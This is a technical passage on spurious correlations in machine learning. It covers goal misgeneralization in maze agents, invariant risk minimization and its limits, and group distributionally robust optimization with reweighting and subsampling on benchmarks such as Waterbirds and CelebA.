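The yellow-object goal is plausible. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent may have learned something even simpler than "yellow object". Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and concluded that the agents learned to detect the object through one particular colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with only the random seed changed could reverse an agent's preference.

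Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did. They trained agents to reach an object of fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had a weaker preference for diamonds.

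Their model of these preferences gives each feature a value. After training on an object with features *i* and *j*, starting from zero, the value of *i* is proportional to Kᵢᵢ + Kᵢⱼ, where K holds fitted numbers for how much training on one feature raises its own value or another's. A feature's effect on its own value is 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. The effect between features is −0.4 for red and cross and 0.4 for red and diamond. The cross therefore gets 8.5 of the 12.6 units of value in a red cross (67%), while the diamond gets 3.9 of the 8.8 in a red diamond (44%). The two features of each object predicted reward equally well, and the difference comes from how easily the network learns each one.

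Brown and Young also trained some agents with a decoy in the maze, a second object that earned no reward. A decoy can separate colour from shape. If the goal is a red cross and the decoy is a red diamond, the agent can't tell them apart by colour. In the simplest version of the model, training reinforces "red" in proportion to the chance that the agent reaches neither object, so this effect fades as the agent learns to reach one or the other. Training continues to reinforce "cross" until the agent reliably chooses the cross. A model fitted only to agents trained without decoys predicted the behaviour of those trained with them almost as well as one fitted to all the agents.

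However, a decoy introduced late in training may not remove an existing preference. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then another, the agents continued to value features of the first object that the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and the second object's new feature gained less value than it would have otherwise. The effect of order was fairly small, since a model that ignored order predicted almost as well. Each agent also had only one training run, with one type of network.

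In CoinRun, adding yellow decoys that give no reward would test whether an agent goes for any yellow object. It is harder to rule out that the agent is trying to reach whatever ends the level, because touching the coin always ends the level, wherever the coin is. Trained agents avoid dying, which also ends the level, so they aren't trying to end it by any means available. But they could still be looking for the object that ends it safely. Testing this would require levels in which the coin gives its reward without ending the level, and another object, such as a door, ends the level without giving any reward.

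## Invariant risk minimization

Editing examples and moving coins both weaken a correlation by adding cases that break it. *Invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, changes the training objective instead of the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that the strength of a spurious correlation often varies between sources of data. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, but look the same in both. Training could use that difference to distinguish the animal from the grass, even though grass is a good predictor of cows in both countries.

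Designers usually throw this information away by pooling the data from all their sources and shuffling them. IRM keeps the sources apart as *environments*, each a batch of data from one set of conditions, and looks for features that have the same relationship to the label in all of them. (Biologists who compare selection on one trait across several habitats also learn from differences between places.)

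IRM descends from *invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016. Their procedure searches for a set of measured variables whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment. The variables must be plausible causes, which rules out single pixels, and the number of sets to search doubles with each extra variable. IRM instead trains a network to learn the features.

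A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what "the same relationship" means. Let X₁ be normally distributed with variance v, let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance v, and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y, and the environments differ in v. When both inputs are used, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 1/(v + 1) and v/(v + 1), or 0.09 and 0.91 when v = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when v = 20. When X₁ is the only input, its best weight is 1 in both environments. Ordinary training on the pooled data would rely almost entirely on X₂, because X₂ predicts Y more accurately in both environments, and the resulting model would make very large errors if the link between X₂ and Y later broke.

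### The two-level objective

IRM splits the model into two parts. The *representation* Φ turns an input into features, and the classifier w turns the features into an output. The objective is to

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every e, no other classifier w̄ makes Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) lower than w does.

Here e runs over the training environments, w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w, and Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The first line is ordinary training, with the environments listed separately. The second line requires the same classifier to be the best choice in every environment, given the features from Φ. If a feature's best weight is large in one environment and small in another, Φ has to leave it out. For the usual losses, the second line means that examples with the same features must have the same average label in every environment.

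The objective has two levels because checking the condition takes a separate minimization for each environment, which would have to be repeated whenever Φ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Φ now produces the model's score directly, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score. The gradient ∇_w measures how steeply the loss in environment e would rise or fall if we scaled all the scores up slightly. Squaring it penalizes a slope in either direction. The designer chooses the penalty's weight, λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. If larger scores would help in one environment and smaller scores in another, the model is probably relying on something more reliable in the first.

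### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label more often than shape does in the two training environments, and much less often at test:

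| | Training environment A | Training environment B | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with label | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Log-odds for shape | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Log-odds for colour | 2.20 | 1.39 | −2.20 |

In this logistic regression, the best weight for a feature that is right with probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data, so its best weight is 1.73, compared with 1.10 for shape. Ordinary training should therefore produce a model that follows colour whenever the two disagree. IRM rules out such a model because colour's best weight differs between the two training environments, while shape's is 1.10 in both.

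A model that uses only colour, with a weight of 1.73, has an IRMv1 penalty of about 0.0075 in each environment. The penalty is the square of the gradient, which is the weight times the difference between the model's confidence (85%) and the actual reliability of colour. The gradient is therefore 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in environment A and +0.087 in environment B. The model's average loss is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the best model that uses only shape, which has no penalty. The shape model therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective once λ exceeds about 19. Minimizing the loss in the worse of the two environments would still favour colour over shape, since colour is more reliable even there.

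The networks' accuracies were:

| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network's training accuracy was slightly above the 85% that colour allows, so it had probably memorized some images. IRMv1 came fairly close to the accuracy of the network given no colour information. IRMv1 trained on the same coloured images as the ordinary network, and its only extra information was the environment each image came from.

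However, the comparison gave IRMv1 an advantage. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the original experimenters chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily, but for IRMv1 they tried random settings and kept the network with the highest worst-case accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. A designer without the test environment can't choose settings this way.

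### Spurious features that pass

IRM detects a spurious feature only if the feature's reliability varies between training environments. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in both environments, its log-odds would be 2.20 in both, and colour would meet the condition as well as shape does. If colour always agreed with the label, a model could use it to reach zero loss in every environment, so training would select colour over shape.

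Like ordinary training, IRM can't distinguish between features that coincide on every training example, because both its loss and its penalty depend only on the model's scores and the labels.

The intended feature can also fail to be invariant. Suppose the handwriting was messier in environment B, so that shape agreed with the label 65% of the time there. The log-odds of agreement would be 1.10 in A and 0.62 in B, so IRMv1 would penalize a model for using shape.

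A subtler problem is that several spurious features can pass together when none of them would pass alone. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove this for linear models, and a small example shows how it works. Let the label be +1 or −1, and let the brightness and texture of the background each equal the label times some strength, plus independent noise of variance 1:

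| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of brightness | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Strength of texture | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Strength of their sum | 2 | 2 |

Brightness is more informative in A and texture is more informative in B, but their sum is equally informative in both. The same classifier on the sum is best in both environments, and it is right 92% of the time. A classifier that used an intended feature with a strength of 1 and the same noise would be right only 84% of the time. The IRM objective is therefore lower for a model that uses only the background than for one that uses only the intended feature. If the strengths of brightness and texture both changed sign in a new environment, the background model would be right only 8% of the time.

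A third environment would rule out the sum unless the two strengths happened to add up to 2 there as well. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, in general, there must be more environments than spurious dimensions. If there are, then apart from degenerate cases every linear model that meets the condition ignores the spurious features. If there aren't, and the environments' strengths are linearly independent, some model that uses spurious features meets the condition and has a lower loss than the best model without them. If the spurious features are informative enough, this is true even of a model that uses only spurious features.

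Arjovsky and colleagues had given roughly N − r + N/r as a sufficient number of environments for linear models, where N is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. For 100 inputs and 10 features, that is 100 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement is usually smaller but still hard to meet. The coloured digits meet it because they have two environments and only one spurious feature. In ordinary photographs, spurious features probably far outnumber the environments available to any designer.

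For nonlinear models, more environments may not help unless they cover most of the conditions in which the model will be used. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the intended features in a region close to the training data. Outside that region, it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained model would. Its penalty is tiny because almost no training examples fall outside the region. With 100 spurious dimensions and one choice of the region's size, their bound implies that fewer than four in a million do. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the region, and if the spurious correlations are strongly reversed there, the model can get over 97% of the examples wrong.

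This theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the model treat each one as a special case. Still, the theorem means that a low penalty on the training environments is weak evidence about distant ones.

### What the practical version misses

IRMv1 checks whether rescaling all the scores would lower the loss in some environment. The full condition rules out every other change of classifier as well. Kamath and colleagues show that this difference matters even when the input is just two bits, one for the shape of a digit and one for its colour. In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time everywhere, and colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in training and 10% at test. They use half the squared error as the loss and assume unlimited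 data. The first two columns give the size of the model's score, whose sign always follows the shape:

| | Score when shape and colour agree | Score when they disagree | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

All three models classify by shape, but colour affects confidence more under IRMv1 than under ordinary training, so the IRMv1 model has the highest test loss. Its scores satisfy the rescaling condition in both training environments, and in any other environment of this kind, but they don't satisfy the full condition. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, the model's score is 0.29, but the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. The full version of IRM would detect this difference. Rescaling can't correct it without making the scores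 worse for images where shape and colour agree.

Adding environments doesn't help here if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each one. Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on digit images with these proportions. IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, so the failure was milder than in the two-bit version. On the original coloured digits, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training on test loss. But if they had chosen the settings using only the training environments, they would have picked a network that did worse than one that always outputs zero.

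Another problem is that no feature has exactly the same reliability in finite samples from two environments, so a strict version of the condition rules out every feature. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM works and changed the reliabilities of shape and colour by half a percentage point or less, about as much as random sampling might. The strict version then produced a model that outputs zero for every image. IRMv1 with a moderate λ was robust to the change, but it switched abruptly to the zero model as λ grew. This is more troubling because nobody has a principled way of choosing λ.

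### Alternatives and comparisons with ordinary training

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the weakness of IRMv1 to the fact that it never compares environments directly. It requires an average in each environment to match a second quantity, but that quantity itself varies between environments when the only allowed change is rescaling. Their method, MRI, requires the average score for a given label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires the same average label for a given score. The practical version of MRI compares the average of score times label across environments.

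In the two-bit example, this average is 0.70 in one environment and 0.67 in the other for the IRMv1 model, so MRI rejects it. For the model that uses only shape, the average is 0.64 in both environments. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI removes all the spurious features from a linear model if the environments are varied enough and outnumber the spurious dimensions. The proof requires the same number of environments as before but covers more kinds of data.

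On the original coloured digits, IRMv1 networks reached 23% test accuracy with the usual penalty and 66% with a better way of enforcing the condition. MRI reached 63% and 65%, respectively. In a second version of the task, IRMv1 and MRI had similar test accuracy, at 91% and 90%, but IRMv1 had a test loss of 0.47, compared with 0.29 for MRI. Accuracy can fail to show a remaining dependence on colour, because a model can follow the shape every time and still be less confident when the colour disagrees.

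MRI makes the stricter assumption that the proportions of the labels and the distribution of the intended features are the same in every environment, so it could fail if one country had different breeds of cow from the others. Neither MRI nor IRMv1 clearly improved on ordinary training on two benchmarks of natural photographs, which Huh and Baidya attribute to a lack of overlap between the environments.

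Other comparisons have been just as discouraging. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who both helped write the original IRM paper, tested nine methods on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best methods available. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that on coloured digits with the colours reversed at test, IRM scored 21.5% and ordinary training 21.1%. IRM's score there is far below the 66.9% in the original paper, probably at least in part because the experimenters chose the settings differently.

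In December 2026 Lopez-Paz acknowledged that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training "was limited". Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, says this is because the objective is hard to minimize and a label contains too little information to show how a model reached its answer. A language model might write that it doesn't recognize the bird but can see water, which would reveal the shortcut if the written reasoning matched how the model reached its answer. Lopez-Paz suggests asking a language model the same question in several contexts, such as from the viewpoints of different medical specialists, and keeping what the answers have in common. The proposal is only a sketch so far, and one model's answers could all repeat an error in its training data.

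Researchers still use the method and its relatives. *RMBRec* (2026), which concerns recommender systems, calls IRMv1 the most widely adopted version, but finds it more stable to penalize differences in loss between environments. (Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results apply to that method as well.)

The most favourable recent results are for text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted shortcuts into three datasets, in three ways for each, and varied the shortcut's strength between two training environments. When they reversed the shortcut at test, IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked, it scored 2 to 12 points lower than ordinary training. IRMv1's advantage generally grew with the difference between the environments,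 and when they did not differ, it did no better than ordinary training.

They also trained classifiers to predict from a short biography which of two professions a person has. The person's gender matched the one typical of the profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none of the test biographies. Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRMv1. The hardest pair was attorneys and paralegals, where accuracy rose from 8% to only 47%.

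A third experiment added actors' names to film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. With a large λ, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57% to 67%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%.

Two features of these experiments made the problem easier. Grunenwald and colleagues kept a pretrained language network fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, so the models could not have learned special cases like those Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. They also built the environments so that one known shortcut varied in reliability. In the biographies, pronouns and first names are separate clues to gender, but their reliability rises and falls together, so they can't offset each other as brightness and texture did. Earlier work reviewed by Grunenwald and colleagues found little benefit when the environments were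 a dataset's natural genres, and more when experimenters built them around a known bias. But a designer who can sort biographies by gender could also balance them by gender, and would then have less need for IRM.

### Invariance, causation and the intended feature

Arjovsky and colleagues present invariance as the main feature of causation. Under their assumptions, a model is invariant across *all* possible environments exactly when it predicts the label from its direct causes alone. These environments cover every intervention that leaves the average effect of those causes on the label unchanged and keeps the noise within limits. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still concludes that IRM recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. The main difficulty is meeting that diversity requirement. In the example, the sum of brightness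 and texture was invariant across the two environments even though it did not cause the label.

A feature that passes IRM's test may also be an effect of the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues generate their intended features from the label, and point out that the same data could arise if the features caused the label. The same is true of the coloured digits. The experimenters derived the label from the shape, but they could have drawn the label first and then picked a digit to match it 75% of the time. The images and labels would have had the same statistics, so IRM would still have favoured shape. Grunenwald and colleagues got good results classifying films by genre from plot descriptions, a task in which they assume that the genre influences the words.

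We also have to say which changes a relationship should be invariant under. Lopez-Paz takes this point from several philosophers. James Woodward holds that a relationship can be invariant under some changes and not others, so calling it "invariant" is incomplete until we specify the changes. Robert Nozick thought we can't know in advance which changes should count, and that scientists work this out along with the facts. Federica Russo, who writes about the social sciences, says there is "no 'golden recipe'" for choosing environments.

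If every hospital put chest drains into the same proportion of patients with collapsed lungs, and into no one else, the drain would be an equally reliable sign in every hospital and would pass IRM's test. It would fail if the designer added a ward of untreated patients as another environment. But the designer would add that ward only after realizing that the classifier should work on untreated patients, and IRM can't supply that knowledge.

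A feature that is invariant and causal may still not be the intended one. Suppose a designer wants a classifier to recognize well-argued product reviews and trains it on readers' votes for "helpful". If readers everywhere vote for longer reviews partly because they are long, length is a cause of the label and has the same effect in every environment. IRM would keep it, and the designer would need different labels rather than votes from more countries.

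## Training for the worst-off group

Minimizing the loss in the worse training environment would not have helped with the coloured digits, but training for the worst case works much better if the designer divides the data by label and spurious feature. The 4,795 Waterbirds training images then fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
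| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that uses only the background gets 4,555 of these images right, or 95%. Its accuracy is 100% in the two large groups and 0% in the two small ones. Average accuracy hides this failure, so Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss in the worst group.

### The objective and its algorithm

Their method is *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO. If L_g is the average loss over the training images in group g, and θ stands for the network's weights, the objective is to

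minimize max_g L_g(θ) over θ.

No mixture of the four groups can have a higher loss than the worst group, so a model with a low training loss on the worst group also has a low training loss on the groups combined in any proportions.

In the two-weight model where the bird is right 90% of the time and the background 95%, ordinary training gives an average loss of 0.04 where the background matches the label and 1.54 where it doesn't. A weight of ln 9 on the bird and zero on the background minimizes the group objective and makes both losses 0.33. Ordinary training on balanced data would give the same weights, but here the background fails to match the label in only 5% of the examples.

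The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick one of the groups at random, with equal chances, and then a random example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where the loss is the model's loss on the example and η is a small number. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's weight.

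Suppose η is 0.1, all four weights start at 0.25, and the loss is 2 in the mismatched groups and 0.05 in the matched ones. If the losses stayed the same while the algorithm picked each group 20 times, each mismatched group would end up with a weight of 0.49 and each matched group with 0.01. In practice, the losses change as the network learns, and the weights change with them.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it less stable than their own algorithm, which they prove approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√T after T steps if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the evidence there is experimental.

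### Why the network must not fit everything

A large network can fit every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. All four group losses then approach zero, whether the network has learned to recognize the birds or has memorized the exceptions, so the objective has almost no loss left to reduce.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong *regularization*, meaning anything that limits how closely a model fits its training data. One kind adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times the sum of the squared weights. For Waterbirds they made this constant 10,000 times larger than usual. The other kind, early stopping, ended training after one pass through the images. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognize blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show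 blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images:

| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, every network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. Group DRO then did no better than ordinary training on CelebA, but it was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds, so its objective probably had some effect before the losses fell to nearly zero. Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO does no better than ordinary training when networks fit the training data this closely, which matches only the CelebA result.

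Regularization made ordinary training do worse on the worst group. When a network can't fit all the training data, fitting the smallest group poorly raises the average loss least. Under the strong penalty, the ordinary network classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

Even a regularized network is less accurate on new images than on its training images, and the gap is larger for small groups. In Waterbirds, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 for the largest, landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues accounted for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, the best value they found for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest, so training gives the smallest group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6%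 to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Reweighting and subsampling

A designer who knows the groups can also balance them without changing the training objective. *Reweighting* trains the network on each group equally often by repeating images from the smaller groups. *Subsampling* discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds.

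In Sagawa and colleagues' own comparison on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% with reweighting, 91.4% with group DRO and 63.7% with ordinary training. They prove that if the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights gives the same model as group DRO. But finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem, and if the loss is non-convex, such weights may not exist.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on four datasets. Two were the image collections, and the other two were text datasets. In MultiNLI, negation words are a spurious sign that two sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are a spurious sign that an online comment is toxic. The method "Just Train Twice" guesses the groups.

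| Method | Needed for every training example | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Label | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Label | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting by label | Label | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweighting by group | Label and spurious feature | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling by group | Label and spurious feature | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
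| Group DRO | Label and spurious feature | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Subsampling did about as well as group DRO on three of the datasets, and each pass through the data took about a seventh of the time. Subsampling also depended much less on regularization. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. This fits the linear case, where removing examples can change the max-margin classifier but repeating them cannot.

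*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for max-margin classifiers, discarding data until the groups are equal in size can lower the worst group's error when extreme examples are fairly common. This happens because the max-margin boundary depends on extreme examples, and a larger group contains more of them.

Group DRO was clearly better than subsampling on MultiNLI. Only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word in the second sentence, so the shortcut is useful in a small part of the data. Subsampling discards 96% of the pairs, so the network loses much of what it could have learned about the rest of the task. Group DRO can put extra weight on the worst groups and still use all the data.

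Ordinary training scored 22 points higher on Waterbirds in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' comparison than in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, and group DRO's lead over it shrank from 28 points to less than 2. Both teams started from the same kind of pretrained network, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method. Much of a robust objective's advantage can therefore come from comparing it with a poorly tuned alternative.

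Results still vary widely. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which retrains only the last layer of each network, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% for ordinary training, and the averages for robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%. These figures leave out 33 of the 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy was below a floor, which differed between methods. Excluding these runs inflates the averages, and the different floors make it hard to compare the methods.

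### Guessing the groups

Labelling the spurious feature in every training example is often impractical. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may not want to reveal their race or gender, and that sorting medical images into subtypes of a disease takes a lot of work.

*Just Train Twice* uses a first network's mistakes to guess which training images belong to the worst-off groups. The designer trains an ordinary network, stopping before it can memorize the exceptions, and collects the training images it gets wrong. The designer then trains a second network on data in which those images are repeated many times. In the original experiments, the second network reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO.

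The first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, so most of them received extra weight. But they made up only 19% of its mistakes. About half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label, probably because waterbirds are less than a quarter of the training data, which biases the network toward predicting "landbird". When the experimenters removed the waterbirds on water from the list of mistakes, worst-group accuracy dropped to 80.7%. So the method works partly by balancing the labels, which may be why reweighting by label alone did at least as well in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' comparison.

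If the first network trains for too long, it makes no mistakes and the second has nothing to correct. Lokhande and colleagues avoid a separate guessing stage when some examples have group labels. They train the network on the assignment of missing labels that gives the highest worst-group loss, among assignments that fit the groups' known or estimated sizes. With high probability, this loss is at least as high as the group DRO loss with the true labels, so lowering it also limits the true worst-group loss.

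All the methods in the table above still need group labels on a *validation set*, a smaller collection of examples that the designer keeps out of training and uses to choose settings. When the experimenters chose settings for Just Train Twice by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its result on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings this way lowered every method's result by at least 10 points on average. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing settings than for training.

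A small number of labels may be enough. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with only 119 validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. However, the Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful, because Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. If its roughly 1,200 images had the same proportions as the training data, only about 14 would show waterbirds on land, and each one would change the measured accuracy for that group by 7 points.

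A method that uses no group labels has nearly matched group DRO. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinarily trained network and average its internal representations of each kind of bird. They treat a waterbird as an exception if its representation is closer to the landbird average than to the waterbird average. They then adjust the representations to remove the difference between the exceptions and the rest, and train a new final classifier. The method reached 91.1% on Waterbirds. On chest X-rays it reached 70.2%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary training and 74.5% for group DRO.

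The method assumes that the spurious feature influences the representation more than the intended one does. In the paper's simple model with 95% matching, the spurious feature must be at least 1.05 times as strong. The adjustment also uses images from the validation set, which on Waterbirds gives the method many more separating cases than the training set contains, though they aren't labeled as such.

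### Differences inside a group

Group DRO protects against changes in the *proportions* of the groups. It assumes that the waterbirds on land in the training data resemble those the classifier will encounter later, which is a strong assumption because there are only 56 training images of them.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this assumption by changing only the smallest or rarest group in three datasets. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, at test. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses at test. In a version of the coloured digits, they turned the images in one of the mismatched groups by 90 degrees at test. The table compares worst-group accuracy before and after each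 change:

| Method | Digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% → 65.9% | 90.6% → 91.7% | 89.3% → 59.8% |
| Blending pairs of training images (LISA) | 73.3% → 42.9% | 89.2% → 79.1% | 89.3% → 60.6% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 59.8% → 28.0% | 90.2% → 89.2% | 80.7% → 50.3% |
| Adding data in stages to a balanced set (PDE) | 72.6% → 65.3% | 90.3% → 84.4% | 91.0% → 56.3% |
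| Jo and colleagues' method | 73.6% → 71.8% | 90.8% → 93.7% | 90.4% → 72.1% |

The two improvements on Waterbirds come from correcting mistakes in the original labels. Three species of landbird, including the western meadowlark, are labeled "waterbird" in the original data, and Jo and colleagues fixed this in their modified version. With correct labels and no shift, group DRO scores 94.1% and their method 95.1%, so the shift lowers the scores by 2.4 and 1.4 points, respectively. The wrong labels also account for some of the remaining errors on the usual version of Waterbirds.

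The shift probably did so little damage on Waterbirds because the training data still contained seabirds over water, from which a network could learn what a gull looks like. Removing the blond men with glasses from CelebA's training data created a new shortcut. None of the remaining men with glasses is blond, so glasses on a man perfectly predict the label "not blond". The four groups are defined only by hair colour and gender, and reweighting them cannot supply a blond man with glasses. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the test accuracies for this group depend on a small number of photographs.

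Jo and colleagues' method adds one step to group DRO. Before computing the loss on an image, it moves the network's internal representation of that image a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. The network therefore has to classify both the training images and anything close to them correctly. The maximum distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training images in the group, so it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. The method has the best result on the shifted datasets, but it still lost 18 points on CelebA.

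### Naming the feature and finding exceptions

To divide the data into groups, someone must already have identified the spurious feature, though not necessarily exactly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant features, such as smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. But lipstick is a close proxy for gender, and the glasses in the modified CelebA data show what can happen when none of the listed features is related to the shortcut.

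Ordinary photographs are also harder than Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is known exactly. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives 91.6% on Waterbirds, but 67.1% and 76.1% on two other image datasets. In that paper, retraining only the last layer did better than group DRO on all three datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), however, found that group DRO generally corrected more but required more computation.

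Group DRO also needs at least some separating cases. If every bird matches its background, two of the four groups are empty, and a classifier that reads only the background can reach zero loss in both of the others. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained networks on Waterbirds with and without the 240 mismatched images. Without them, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, and that of ordinary training from 74.9% to 33.4%. (The scores with all the images are lower than in some other comparisons partly because they stopped training according to average accuracy.)

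Their own method started with no mismatched images, made its own, and reached about 92%. They marked the birds in 287 photographs and trained a small network to find the birds in the rest. A program then cut out each bird, filled in the hole and pasted the bird onto a background from another photograph. The method needs no group labels, but it works only if the designer knows that the spurious feature is somewhere in the background.

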